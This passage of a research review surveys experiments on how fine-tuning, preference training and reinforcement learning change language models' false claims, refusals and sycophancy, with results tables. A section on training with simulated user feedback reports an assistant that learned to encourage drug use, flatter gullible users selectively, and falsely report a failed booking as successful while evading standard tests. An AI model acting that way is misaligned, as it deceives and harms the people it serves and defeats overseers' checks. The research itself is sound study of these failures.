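Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing it. They took 3,468 prompts and answers from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations, and split each answer into claims. For every claim that required knowledge, they wrote five questions and sampled two answers to each from the base model, Qwen3 4B. Another model then rewrote the answers without the claims that the base model could not recall consistently, or as refusals if too little was left to answer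 the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned on the rewritten answers.

The study compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning and three other ways of matching the answers to the model's knowledge. Each tuned model then wrote biographies of 500 people, and a program checked the claims against Wikipedia. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims, approx. |
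|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 |
| Base model's own | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 9,800 |
| Base model's own, fact-checked | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 5,000 |
| Original, without claims the base model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 |
| Original, without claims the base model can't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 |

Removing the claims that the model could not recall cut unsupported claims by more than three quarters. But it also halved supported claims, and the model refused to write half of the biographies. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the model being more cautious. Some of this caution may come from the refusals in the rewritten data, which work like the "I don't know" labels in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

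Removing improbable claims gives cleaner support for the conjecture, because it reduced unsupported claims by about a third and hardly changed refusals or supported claims. Training on the base model's own answers did not help, probably because those answers already contained invented claims. Becker and colleagues also report reproducing the effect by changing only the share of known claims in the training data.

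### How large the effect is likely to be in practice

The experiments in which models forget the most use far more unfamiliar material than ordinary instruction data contains. Becker and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B could already recall 79.4% of the claims in the OpenAssistant instruction data that required knowledge. PaLM 2-S lost over 40% of its most reliable answers only after 50 passes over nothing but unknown facts, and unknown examples did almost no harm when training stopped at the best point. A developer who tunes a model for a few passes on mixed data should expect much less forgetting.

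Early stopping is a less dependable safeguard than those results suggest. Gekhman and colleagues note that a mixture of tasks may have no single best stopping point, and they did not test such a mixture. Dang and colleagues saw severe losses after only three passes when one type of fact was entirely new. Real data could include an entirely new type of fact, for instance in questions about a specialised product, even if most of its facts are familiar.

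Developers often tune small models on answers from much larger ones, as the Olmo 3 team did with GPT-4.1. The larger model probably stores many facts that the smaller one lacks, so this tuning may teach the smaller model to invent facts. The OpenAssistant results suggest that even a modest share of unfamiliar claims can make a model invent more in long answers. To avoid this, Meta's Llama 3 team aligned its instruction-tuning examples with what the models had learned in pre-training, according to Gekhman and colleagues.

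## Experiments that change the reward for factual answers

Researchers can test how preference training and reinforcement learning affect false facts by changing which answers the training favours and comparing the resulting models.

### Correcting the preference labels

Raters sometimes prefer a fluent answer to a true one. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a rater may choose a confident sentence about Sydney over a bare "Canberra". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They measured the effect of such choices by running DPO on seven instruction-tuned models. They took preference pairs from Skywork, a public collection, and added false answers that a language model had written. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer in the final 45,000 pairs as factual or not. It also scored the trained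 models' answers from 0 to 10, and answers that scored below 5 counted as hallucinations.

| Hallucination rate | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

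Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in the two that started with the highest rates. The average rose slightly, from 22.0% to 22.1%.

The last column shows the results of the modified method, F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO). F-DPO first swaps the labels of any pair in which the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true. It then gives extra weight to pairs with only one true answer by subtracting a large constant from the gap in reward between the two answers. In ordinary DPO, a pair's effect on the model weakens as this gap grows, so the subtraction keeps the effect near full strength for much longer.

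Swapping the labels is the more informative change because it leaves the prompts and answers the same. Chaduvula and colleagues trained five of the models on swapped labels with ordinary DPO, and all five hallucinated less than they did with the original labels. Four ended below their starting rates, and Llama 3 8B ended within 0.2 points of its starting rate. The original labels must therefore have caused some of the harm.

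The extent of the harm from ordinary preference data is less certain. The researchers rebalanced the combinations of true and false answers, so preferred falsehoods may have been more common than in the original collection. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could score higher by learning its mistakes. TruthfulQA provides a check because it has its own answer key. Qwen2.5 14B chose the correct option on 50.0% of its questions before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

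### False statements in rewarded reasoning

Reinforcement learning can reinforce falsehoods even when it rewards only correct answers. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. When that answer is correct, training makes the whole text more probable, including the reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after suggesting that the mountain is in Arizona and then retracting the claim, where the reward also reinforces the sentence about Arizona.

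The researchers trained six open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families on questions from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, which asks about particular stories and articles. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

For each training question that a model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, Atmakuru and Goyal picked a correct attempt. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find a false statement in that attempt's reasoning and turn it into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one option and three plausible alternatives. They then gave this question to checkpoints from before and after the model trained on the attempt. For comparison, they did the same with unrewarded false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set.

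The models chose the rewarded false statements 4.83 percentage points more often after training, and the unrewarded ones 0.17 points more often. The increase lasted through a second pass over the data. In a test on QuALITY, a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the increase by only about half a point.

Retracting a statement made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the increase was 3.9 points for statements the model didn't retract and 3.8 points for those it did. In mathematics, trying a wrong approach and then abandoning it can help a model find the answer. When a question only requires recalling a fact, doing this gives training more false statements to reinforce. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement.

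The effect was strongest on hard questions, which may be due to how GRPO weights attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is correct, that attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6. If seven are correct, each gets only about 0.4. Training therefore reinforces a false statement about seven times as strongly when it appears in the only correct attempt at a hard question as when it appears in one of seven correct attempts at an easier one.

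Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. On average, the models chose it 29.5% of the time before training rewarded an attempt containing the false statement and 22.3% afterwards, a fall of 7.23 points. Atmakuru and Goyal describe this as a loss of abstention, although rejecting listed options is easier than volunteering "I don't know".

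Choosing a false statement from a list is also different from writing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn against treating their scores as hallucination rates. They did find that the models' probability of writing the rewarded statements rose sharply after the relevant update, while their probability of writing the unrewarded ones did not. But the unrewarded statements concern different questions, so this difference could arise because any training on a question makes false statements about it more familiar, whether or not they are rewarded. Comparing the rewarded statements with false ones from failed attempts at the same questions would show more clearly whether the reward matters.

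### Fewer refusals after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement finetuning can also make a model less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but all the problems had answers, so that reply was never rewarded. They then tested the models on problems with a missing or contradictory condition. On one set of these problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The other three models also refused less often.

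When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals on those, the same model refused 85% of the unanswerable test problems. Its accuracy on ordinary problems fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a competition set. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable and needed 30%.

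The new habit carried over to factual questions with no known answer, such as where all the aliens are. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 99% of these after training on the mixture, compared with 9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment can't show whether the model had learned to recognise unanswerable factual questions or had started refusing factual questions in general.

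In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in a published model. They tested the Tülu 3 checkpoints on questions a model should decline, such as those with a false premise or too little information. Post-training as a whole made the model decline more of these questions than its Llama 3.1 base did, but RLVR reversed part of the gain. They also found that fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average in two larger models. Both of those models were trained to imitate another model's reasoning, however, so that figure is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

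Later work confirms that unanswerable training questions can restore refusals, sometimes at a higher price. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that use a search tool and varied the share of unanswerable questions:

| Unanswerable share of training questions | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 52.3% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 45.7% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
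| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 17.3% |

Increasing the mixture from 10% to 30% removed 28 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 18 right ones. In a different set-up that gave the model a "cold start" before reinforcement learning, the 10% mixture left refusals at 0.1%, probably because the model almost never refused during training and so there were few refusals to reward.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) tries to make refusals more useful. On unanswerable questions, its reward gives partial credit for abstaining and a further 0.7 for correctly identifying the missing information. It also penalises refusing answerable questions.

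### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) designed a reward to reduce false statements. They collected web pages relevant to each training prompt and had a language model check each answer against those pages. An answer earned a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicted the pages and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also earned 1 because it contradicted nothing.

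They applied this reward to Qwen3 8B, which had already been through full post-training. In biographies and other long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The biographies became much shorter, with 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On two sets of short questions, for which the prompt allowed the model to abstain, the results were:

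| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

The model withheld 2.4 correct answers per 100 questions on PopQA, which covers obscure facts, and 4.6 on GPQA, a science test. Training had not erased this knowledge, since the model's accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training when the prompt required an answer.

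A model that always said "I don't know" would earn the maximum reward, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps it answering. As in the theory of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward. Correct answers and abstentions have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor, and wrong answers become less likely.

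Suppose the factor is 100 relative to wrong answers, and the starting model abstains 2% of the time on each of two questions. If it starts out answering the first correctly 60% of the time, it would abstain about 3% of the time after training. If it starts out answering the second correctly 1% of the time, it would abstain about 50% of the time after training. The model thus learns to abstain mainly where it used to be wrong, without any explicit measure of what it knows. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model instead earned the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers.

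They also trained the same model with other rewards. Rewarding it according to a language model's ratings of overall quality raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. The ratings seemed to depend little on accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Rewarding the percentage of claims that the web pages supported lowered the share of false claims to 40.6%, but the model's answers became vaguer, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7% to 42.2%.

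The success of the contradiction reward shows that reinforcement learning can control how often Qwen3 states falsehoods, but not that it caused them. Qwen3 8B made these errors before the experiment, and they could have originated at any earlier stage of training. Its accuracy when forced to answer suggests that most of the wrong answers concerned facts it never knew, which points to pre-training as the source. Training with this reward taught the model almost no new facts, but changed how it responded when it didn't know the answer.

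### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also keep answering and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with every answer. The reward was

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts.

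If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p². When p is 30%, the model's average reward is 0.09 if it states 30% confidence and −0.4 if it states 100%. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that this is not true for every measure of calibration. With a logarithmic score, a model can get a higher reward by giving an answer that has no chance of being right and stating zero confidence in it.

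They started two runs from the base model, one with this reward and one with ordinary RLVR, on questions that came with ten or fewer paragraphs of evidence, some of it incomplete:

| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
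| With the confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RLVR reduced calibration error on the training task, but only because the model was right more often. The trained model's calibration error of 0.37 matches its 37% rate of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed near certainty every time. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

The confidence reward made the model's stated confidence in its answers more accurate, which a product could use to decide which answers to show. It did not make the model withhold correct answers or, on the trained task, give fewer wrong ones. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty reduced calibration error on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement. The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, and the model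 sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

### Different rewards from the same starting model

Kalai and colleagues argued that giving no credit for "I don't know" teaches models to guess, but they didn't test this. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *KARL*. They trained copies of two instruction-tuned models on the same 19,200 factual questions, using GRPO with different rewards.

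The first reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The second, from *TruthRL* (2025), gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Kalai and colleagues propose the same scoring for a confidence threshold of 50%. Gao and colleagues' own reward, KARL, depends on whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one of the model's sampled attempts is correct, a correct answer earns +1, and an error or abstention earns −1. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1 and an error earns −1.

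| Natural Questions | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Correct answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Correct answers only | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Three-level reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

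Rewarding only correct answers eliminated abstention in both models, as expected from the argument, but its effect on wrong answers differed. Across four sets of questions, three of them not used in training, wrong answers fell on every set for Llama and rose on every set for Qwen. Llama had rarely abstained to begin with, so it had few abstentions to turn into errors, and its accuracy improved considerably. Qwen had abstained on a third of the Natural Questions, and many of those abstentions became errors.

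Whether KARL reduces the number of correct answers depends on the comparison. After KARL training, Llama gave 4.0 more correct answers per 100 questions than before training, but 13.6 fewer than the copy trained on correct answers only. In both models, the three-level reward led to fewer errors than KARL but also fewer correct answers.

The three-level reward should teach a model to abstain only when it is less than 50% sure, but Gao and colleagues found that training can make the model abstain too often before it learns this threshold. Early on, many groups of attempts contain only errors and abstentions, and the reward favours abstaining in all of them. The model therefore becomes more inclined to abstain in general, even on questions it could have answered. In one run with small batches, Llama soon abstained on everything. All its attempts then received the same reward, so GRPO had nothing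 to reinforce.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar collapse into abstention on school mathematics. If abstaining earns b, a correct answer earns r and the model is right with probability p, their simplest theory predicts that training favours answering when pr is greater than b. Their model solved about 70% of the problems before training, so training should start to favour abstaining once it earns about 70% as much as a correct answer. At the end of training, the model still answered at least 60% of new problems when the payoff for answering was high enough, but 20% or fewer when it was low enough. In line with the theory, no run collapsed into abstention when the reward for abstaining was below the 70% threshold.

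KARL avoids the trap by training in two stages. The first stage rewards only correct answers on half the questions, so groups of answers to those questions that contain only errors and abstentions have no effect. The second stage uses the KARL reward on every question. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers for the whole first stage, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not reverse this because there were no abstentions left to reward.

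## Experiments that raise or lower sycophancy through training data

Researchers can isolate what makes a model more sycophantic by starting several training runs from the same checkpoint and varying one feature of the training data, such as which model wrote the replies or how warm they sound.

### Preference pairs without visible sycophancy

Blank and colleagues used this method to explain why DPO raised Olmo 3 7B's capitulation rate from 12% to 32%. Their test has 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions that every model in the study initially answered correctly. A user then objects in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", without naming another answer. The capitulation rate is the share of these exchanges in which the model changes to a wrong answer.

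The preference data contains almost nothing like this. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations with more than one turn, and a search of those found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, the chosen and rejected answers both did what the user asked and differed only in quality.

The model might still have learned a general habit of agreeing. To check this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's position. About 6% of answers did so, among both the chosen and the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. For true claims, the figure was 87.3%. The data therefore favoured correcting mistaken users, yet the trained model gave in more often. (Human preference data shows a weaker version of this pattern, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found.)

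The covariance argument still holds here, but it depends on the reward for the particular prompt. The pairs contain no objections like those in the test, so any reward for giving in to them must generalise from other prompts, and rating the pairs for agreement does not reveal that reward.

### The models that wrote the answers

In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, Qwen3-32B had a capitulation rate of 13.6%, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. DPO on these Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of 35% (38.1% in the paper's detailed results). DPO on the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, with answers from 23 models, produced a rate of 21%.

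Swapping the labels on the Qwen pairs cut the rate to 0.6%, but it isn't a usable remedy because the model also learned to write like the weaker Qwen model. It scored 39% on the full MMLU test, compared with 58% for the model trained on the original labels. Part of that difference comes from wordy replies that reached the length limit before giving an answer.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why the source models matter. Take two answers to a prompt, y₁ and y₂, one from each model. Let p_C(y) be an answer's probability under the model that writes the chosen answers, and p_R(y) its probability under the model that writes the rejected ones. The odds that y₁ is the chosen answer are

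[p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁)] ÷ [p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂)].

DPO treats the logarithm of these odds as the difference in reward between the two answers. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)).

An answer earns a high reward if it is typical of one model and untypical of the other, even if the difference has nothing to do with quality. Blank and colleagues approximate the reward for giving in by ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the two source models give in. For the Qwen pair this is ln(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1. The approximation assumes that a reward learned from ordinary prompts carries over to objections.

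To test the predictor, they rewrote the answers with other pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families and trained 15 new versions of Olmo 3 7B. The log ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' capitulation rates (R² = 0.76). Some of the results, including the original pairing, were:

| Chosen / rejected source | Source models' rates | Log ratio | Rate after DPO (12.5% before) |
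|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B / 0.6B | 5.3% / 0.6% | +2.2 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 14B / 4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B / 14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | +0.2 | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B / 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B / 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 1B / 8B | 24.2% / 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |

The relative size of the two source models could instead explain the changes. Qwen3 14B and 4B give in about equally often, but choosing the larger model's answers doubled the trained model's rate, and choosing the smaller model's answers roughly halved it. The sign of the log ratio correctly predicts the direction of the change in 14 of the 16 pairings. The rule that choosing the larger model's answers raises capitulation is also right in 14. The log ratio does better on the OLMo 2 pairs, where the smaller model is more sycophantic,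 though one of those changes is too small to mean much.

Larger models might give in more often because they usually follow instructions better, and six of the 11 objections tell the model to correct itself, try again or acknowledge a mistake. Blank and colleagues did not separate instruction-following from sycophancy.

The effect is not limited to Olmo 3. Tülu 3 8B's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during its original DPO stage, which used answers from many models. Training the same instruction-tuned checkpoint on the same prompts with the Qwen pairing instead raised the rate to 27.0%. Checkpoint comparisons had suggested that the effect of preference training depends on the recipe, and this experiment confirms it because only the preference data changed.

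### Learning from contrast

Blank and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 checkpoint to imitate only the chosen answers. This raised capitulation from 12.5% to 21.3%, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 31.6%. Weak training is an unlikely explanation for the smaller rise, because the imitation run used a learning rate five times as high.

Imitation training makes a model behave more like whoever wrote the answers. Contrastive training also makes it behave less like the rejected answers, and can make its behaviour more extreme than that of either source model. The version trained on the Qwen pairs gave in 38.1% of the time, nearly three times as often as Qwen3-32B itself.

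Six other preference methods that use both good and bad examples produced rates from 32% to 45%, so the effect isn't specific to DPO's formula. The 45% figure is unreliable because almost half of that model's second replies contained no readable answer.

### Why removing examples did not help

If a small number of examples caused the rise, a developer could delete them. To try to find such examples, Blank and colleagues measured how DPO changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, then scored each training pair by how closely the difference between its two answers matched that change. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs, almost a quarter of the data, hardly reduced capitulation. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

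Their other method was meant to find the pairs most likely to teach a model to give in. They added an instruction to yield to social pressure and scored each pair by how much this raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With Olmo 3's own training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs made the model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones. The method did work on an older preference collection, so a flaw in the method does not explain this result.

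Training on random samples of the Qwen pairs helps to explain these failures:

| Qwen pairs used | Capitulation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Each pair seems to contribute a little, and 75,000 pairs are enough to match the effect of the full DPO stage. Removing 60,000 pairs from a collection of 260,000 leaves plenty of others with the same tendency.

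### Two measurements of the same DPO stage

Yang and colleagues tested the same Olmo 3 checkpoints and found that DPO raised the SycEval score only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The two studies used tests that differ in almost every way.

Blank and colleagues tested every model on the same multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They used only questions that all 49 models answered correctly, so the questions were fairly easy. A program read a single letter from each model's second reply. Yang and colleagues used SycEval, which has mathematics and medical questions that call for a written answer. They challenged each checkpoint on the answers it got right, so the set of challenged answers differed between checkpoints. The model could write at length in its second reply, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the new answer was correct.

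The wording of the challenge is probably the most important difference. Every SycEval challenge includes a wrong answer, and half of them come before the question. The challenge in the main MMLU test doesn't include an alternative answer, but Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that do, such as "No, the answer is B. Correct yourself immediately."

| Checkpoint | MMLU, objection only | MMLU, wrong answer named | SycEval |
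|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, instruction-tuned | 12.5% | 97.5% | 60.5% |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% | 63.8% |
| Olmo 3, released | 33.0% | 94.5% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3, instruction-tuned | 11.4% | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% | 45.1% |
| Tülu 3, released | 5.3% | 65.7% | 45.7% |

When the prompt named a wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in almost every time even before DPO, so DPO could not raise the rate much. The large effect disappears in the same study, on the same questions, when the wording changes. This ceiling does not fully explain the small rise on SycEval, where scores were not close to 100%. The Tülu 3 results are simpler because all three measures fell during DPO.

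Yang and colleagues' results support the claim that most of Olmo 3's tendency to adopt a suggested wrong answer developed before preference training. They don't rule out harm from preference data, because an average over these challenges can miss a large change in the response to a bare objection. Blank and colleagues' experiments show that one choice of preference data causes such a change. But this doesn't establish that DPO is the main source of sycophancy in general, or explain why the instruction-tuned model already adopted a named wrong answer 97.5% of the time.

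### Changing the data or the objective

Blank and colleagues recommend that developers choose source models with similar rates of sycophancy or have a judge select answers from a large pool of models. The second method only partly fixes the problem for Olmo 3, since the GPT-judged pairs still raised its capitulation rate from 12.5% to 21%.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective rather than the preference data. They found a direction in the model's activations that tracks sycophancy. During DPO, they measured how much the model's preference for the chosen answer depended on that direction, and added the square of this dependence to the training loss as a penalty. The model may still detect that an answer agrees with the user, but training discourages it from preferring the answer for that reason.

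The penalty reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities. Changing the data or the loss alone had failed in the same setting. The penalty applies to every pair, so the developer doesn't have to find particular bad examples, which helps when the tendency is spread thinly through the data. But it requires a direction that captures the right behaviour, and training can change how the model represents that behaviour.

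Training examples can also target sycophancy directly, as the synthetic data of Wei and colleagues did. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models, each with about eight billion parameters, on 4,803 examples that matched the tone to the task. About 15% of the examples gave firm replies to prompts that invite sycophancy. On opinion questions, the share of answers that did not side with the user rose from 3.7% to 9.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, and by less than two percentage points in the other two models. All three still sided with the user over 90% of the time.

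### Training for warmth

A developer may want an assistant to sound kinder without changing what it says. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026; first reported in a 2025 preprint) tested whether this is possible. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five finished assistants on the result: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

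On questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when a question included a sad remark and 11 points when it included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

Warmth training increased agreement with false beliefs, but about two thirds of the 11-point gap may reflect a general loss of accuracy, because the warm models also made 7.4 points more errors when the user stated no belief.

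To check whether fine-tuning of any kind might have caused that loss, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies in a cold, direct style. Their error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were also shorter than the originals, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking models in the system prompt to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect.

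Shi and colleagues challenged this explanation with a control that the original study lacked. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models on either the original replies or warm rewrites.

| | Before | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA): Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Misconceptions: Qwen3 8B | 82% | 73% | 76% |
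| Misconceptions: DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA): Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Trivia: Qwen3 8B | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| Trivia: DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49% | 35% | 44% |

On questions about misconceptions, training on the original replies hurt performance roughly as much as training on the warm ones. On trivia, training on the warm replies hurt performance more in two models and less in the third. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the mismatch between long conversations and short test questions.

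That explanation fits small models better than large ones. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on models with at least 32 billion parameters, and Llama 8B was the only one of their five models to lose general knowledge after warmth training. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations. Neither study compared original, warm and cold replies in the same models. That comparison would separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of the tone.

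The challenge is weaker on sycophancy itself. Before any further training, the models already sided with the user on about 94–96% of the opinion questions, so the test had little room to show an increase. The test also measured agreement with opinions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors after a false factual claim.

Graders can also mistake a warm tone for sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) compares replies that have the same warm opening and reasoning but different conclusions. It gives examples of warm replies that ELEPHANT's emotional validation scorer flags as sycophantic but another judge rates as not sycophantic. Some of the rise in social sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured after instruction tuning may therefore reflect a warmer tone.

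### Training on simulated users

An earlier experiment tested what happens when user approval is the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant to give more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, then collected ratings on its new replies.

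Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and to endorse extreme political views. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the simulated user could not see the error.

The assistant could also learn to flatter selectively. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged those users and generally gave the others appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no increase, so a developer relying on them could have missed the problem.

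Adding safety examples during training did little to prevent the harm. Using another model to remove problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These results show how sycophantic a model can become when the reward favours agreement, but not how often real users reward agreement. Williams and colleagues specified the simulated users' preferences and acknowledge that the ratings do not represent real feedback in every setting. The descriptions of vulnerable users also gave the model clearer cues than a real conversation might.

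### Model size and realistic training

Blank and colleagues trained only models with seven or eight billion parameters and tested one kind of sycophancy, on factual multiple-choice questions. But they used real preference data and a real training recipe, which makes their result more relevant to practice than one from invented feedback. Fel and colleagues extended the setting to 32 billion parameters.

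The warmth experiments included GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, but they only briefly fine-tuned finished assistants, so a developer who trains for both warmth and accuracy from the start might get a different result. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotional remark and a factual question may be rare in practice.

Blank and colleagues report one result for each pair of source models, with error ranges that cover variation between test exchanges but not between training runs. Chance in training is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 38.1% against 0.6%, but it might explain smaller differences, such as those between the OLMo 2 pairings. Repeated training runs would help show which differences are reliable.

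## Traces of both failures inside the models

A base model that never flatters anyone may have no tendency to flatter, or it may have learned one from its training text without showing it. Researchers can't tell which from its answers alone, so some examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

### How to find and test a direction

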